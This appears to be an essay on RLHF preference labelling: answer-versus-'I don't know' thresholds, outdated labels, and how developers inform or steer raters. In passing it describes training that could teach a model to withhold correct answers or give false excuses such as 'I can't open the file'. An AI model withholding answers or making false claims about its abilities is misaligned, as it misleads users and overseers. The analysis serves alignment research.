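The nearest thing to the cliff road for a chatbot is a question it can seldom answer correctly. It can give a bold answer, which is sometimes right, or say that it doesn't know. How often must it be right before the bold answer is worth giving? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general rule for the kind of scoring that Goldberg suggested, meant for tests of language models. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds.)

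Suppose a right answer is worth 1, "I don't know" is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −3, and a model is right on 60% of a certain kind of question. Raters look up every answer and judge the output alone, so they prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Answering therefore wins 60% of comparisons with "I don't know", and a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will score answering about 0.4 points higher. But the expected value of answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should have said "I don't know".

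The raters did nothing wrong, but their comparisons don't record how bad a mistake is, so the labels put the threshold for answering instead of hedging at 50%. Below 50%, raters who judge only the output already teach the model to hedge. If a model is right 30% of the time, its confident answers lose 70 of every 100 comparisons with a hedge, and the raters don't need to know how often it is right.

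When the model's accuracy is between 50% and 75%, a rater who knew that accuracy and how harmful mistakes are could make allowance by always choosing "I don't know", even over a correct answer. This would correct the threshold but give false information about the facts. A reward model that can recognise correct answers would learn to score them lower, and the model would learn to withhold them.

It seems better for raters to judge whether an answer is right, and for the developer to measure how often the model is right and set the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the confidence threshold for answering, partly because no single model is best at every threshold when it is left unstated. Stating the threshold in raters' guidelines would give raters a rule to use instead of a guess about the model. But the proposal is for tests, and nobody seems to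 have tried it on preference labels.

Some direct evidence from language models suggests that the most useful set of labels depends on the learner. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked preference pairs by how badly trial models predicted the raters' choices after training on other pairs. Training on the hardest pairs made four models worse. Mislabelling doesn't seem to be the main reason, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. The best share of the data to use rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

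These models are small by current standards, and a hard pair isn't the same as an answer the model seldom gets right. Still, Gao and colleagues left pairs out to match the data to the model only after the raters had finished. No rater had to guess what the model could learn, and the developer can restore the omitted pairs for a larger model.

The case for raters making allowance for what the model can do is strongest for actions that can't be undone, such as a coding agent's edit to a live database. Even then, a developer can let the agent practise on a copy and find out how often it fails, without asking raters to predict it.

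### What happens to old labels when the model improves?

A label that makes allowance for a model's weakness goes out of date once the weakness is fixed. The rater chose the inland road because the car was clumsy, but the label records only the choice. If the developer reuses the label for a better car, that car will be too cautious.

Labels still go out of date when raters judge the output alone, but more slowly. Suppose a model was right on 30% of a type of question when raters compared its answers with "I don't know", and its successor is right on 90%. With equal numbers of old and new labels, answers beat "I don't know" in 60% of comparisons, and a reward model that can't check the answers scores them only 0.4 points higher. With the new labels alone, the difference would be 2.2 points. If the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, the old labels do little harm, because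 the answers that were right then are still right.

A model's statements about itself are the most likely to become false as its abilities change. "I can't open the file" may have been honest when the rater chose it, but once the model can open files, training on that label rewards a false excuse.

One remedy is to discard old labels. The Atari agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* learned from a reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would have enough influence as the agents' behaviour changed. There may be another reason to do this, since the virtual dogs' trainers praised or blamed the same step depending on what they had seen before. But discarding all the old labels is wasteful when each costs several dollars. A developer who stores the model version, its tools and the rater's instructions with each label can discard or replace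 only the labels that a change affects.

### Can developers give raters the right expectations?

Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, but add that this works only if raters can make sense of the information. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) gives modest grounds for optimism. Telling participants where an AI tended to fail helped them in two of three tasks, one involving reviews and the other pictures of birds. In the third, which used satellite images, the descriptions helped at first, but by the end participants who had them did about as well as people with no AI. The participants were using the AI's answers to do a task, not producing training labels.

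Their other suggestion is to show raters the current model's behaviour at intervals during training. The videos in their driving study shifted preferences, but they showed very good or very bad driving, and a representative sample is less vivid. If a car goes over the cliff on one trip in twenty, about 60% of raters who each watch ten random trips will see no fall. A count, such as 5 falls in 100 trips, would inform them better.

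A few examples may not change a firm opinion either. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) raises this possibility in a study of people who corrected labels suggested by an AI. Participants who liked AI less were more accurate, because they let fewer of its mistakes stand. Even a perfect sample shows only what the model can do today, whereas the theory concerns what it will be able to do after training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead taught people a specific rule for comparing clips. Participants learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses points for each move and gains them for collecting coins and reaching its destination. One group learned to compare clips by partial return, the points scored within the clip, and another by regret, the points lost through imperfect play. With 10 people in each group, both trained groups made choices significantly closer to the rule they were taught than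 an untrained group did.

When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game about a spaceship, only the training on partial return carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and untrained people's judgments were already fairly close to the regret rule. Following a rule more closely didn't guarantee better reward functions. In the delivery game, labels from people trained on partial return produced worse reward functions than the untrained group's labels, which the researchers attribute to the limits of partial return itself.

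Changing only the question on the screen takes far less effort. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. A question about better decision-making had no significant effect, but each group had only 9 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

None of these experiments taught raters about an agent's limits, but they suggest that developers should tell raters whether to judge the output alone or make allowance for what the model can do, and give them practice. Otherwise some raters will do one and some the other, and the developer won't be able to tell from the labels which they did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for language models that work through longer tasks than for single responses, where the rules largely coincide.

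### When does informing raters become steering them?

The methods that correct raters' beliefs about a model can also mislead them. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could hide a model's failures to get the labels it wants, and they recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the current model does. A company that wants a bolder product can mislead its raters without lying, by showing them ten real successes and no failures.

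A selection of clips can mislead raters even if every clip is genuine, so accuracy is too weak a standard. A better test is whether the developer would have shown the same information if that information had pushed the labels the other way. Developers can make this easier to check by choosing the clips at random, fixing the number in advance and keeping a group of raters who don't see them. They can also include pairs of equally safe roads, where information about the car's driving shouldn't change the labels.

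Training raters to follow a rule is harder to judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. The researchers set the points in their games, so participants had a score to maximise and their own values hardly mattered. A chatbot's raters have no such score. If a rater who thinks a lucky guess deserves no credit is trained to judge only the result, they may stop expressing a value the developer would have wanted to know about.

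How much this matters depends on which of Coyne's roles the rater plays. A rule about what to reward is an ordinary instruction for raters who extend the designers' judgement, but raters who represent the public should decide for themselves how much risk is worth taking to arrive early.
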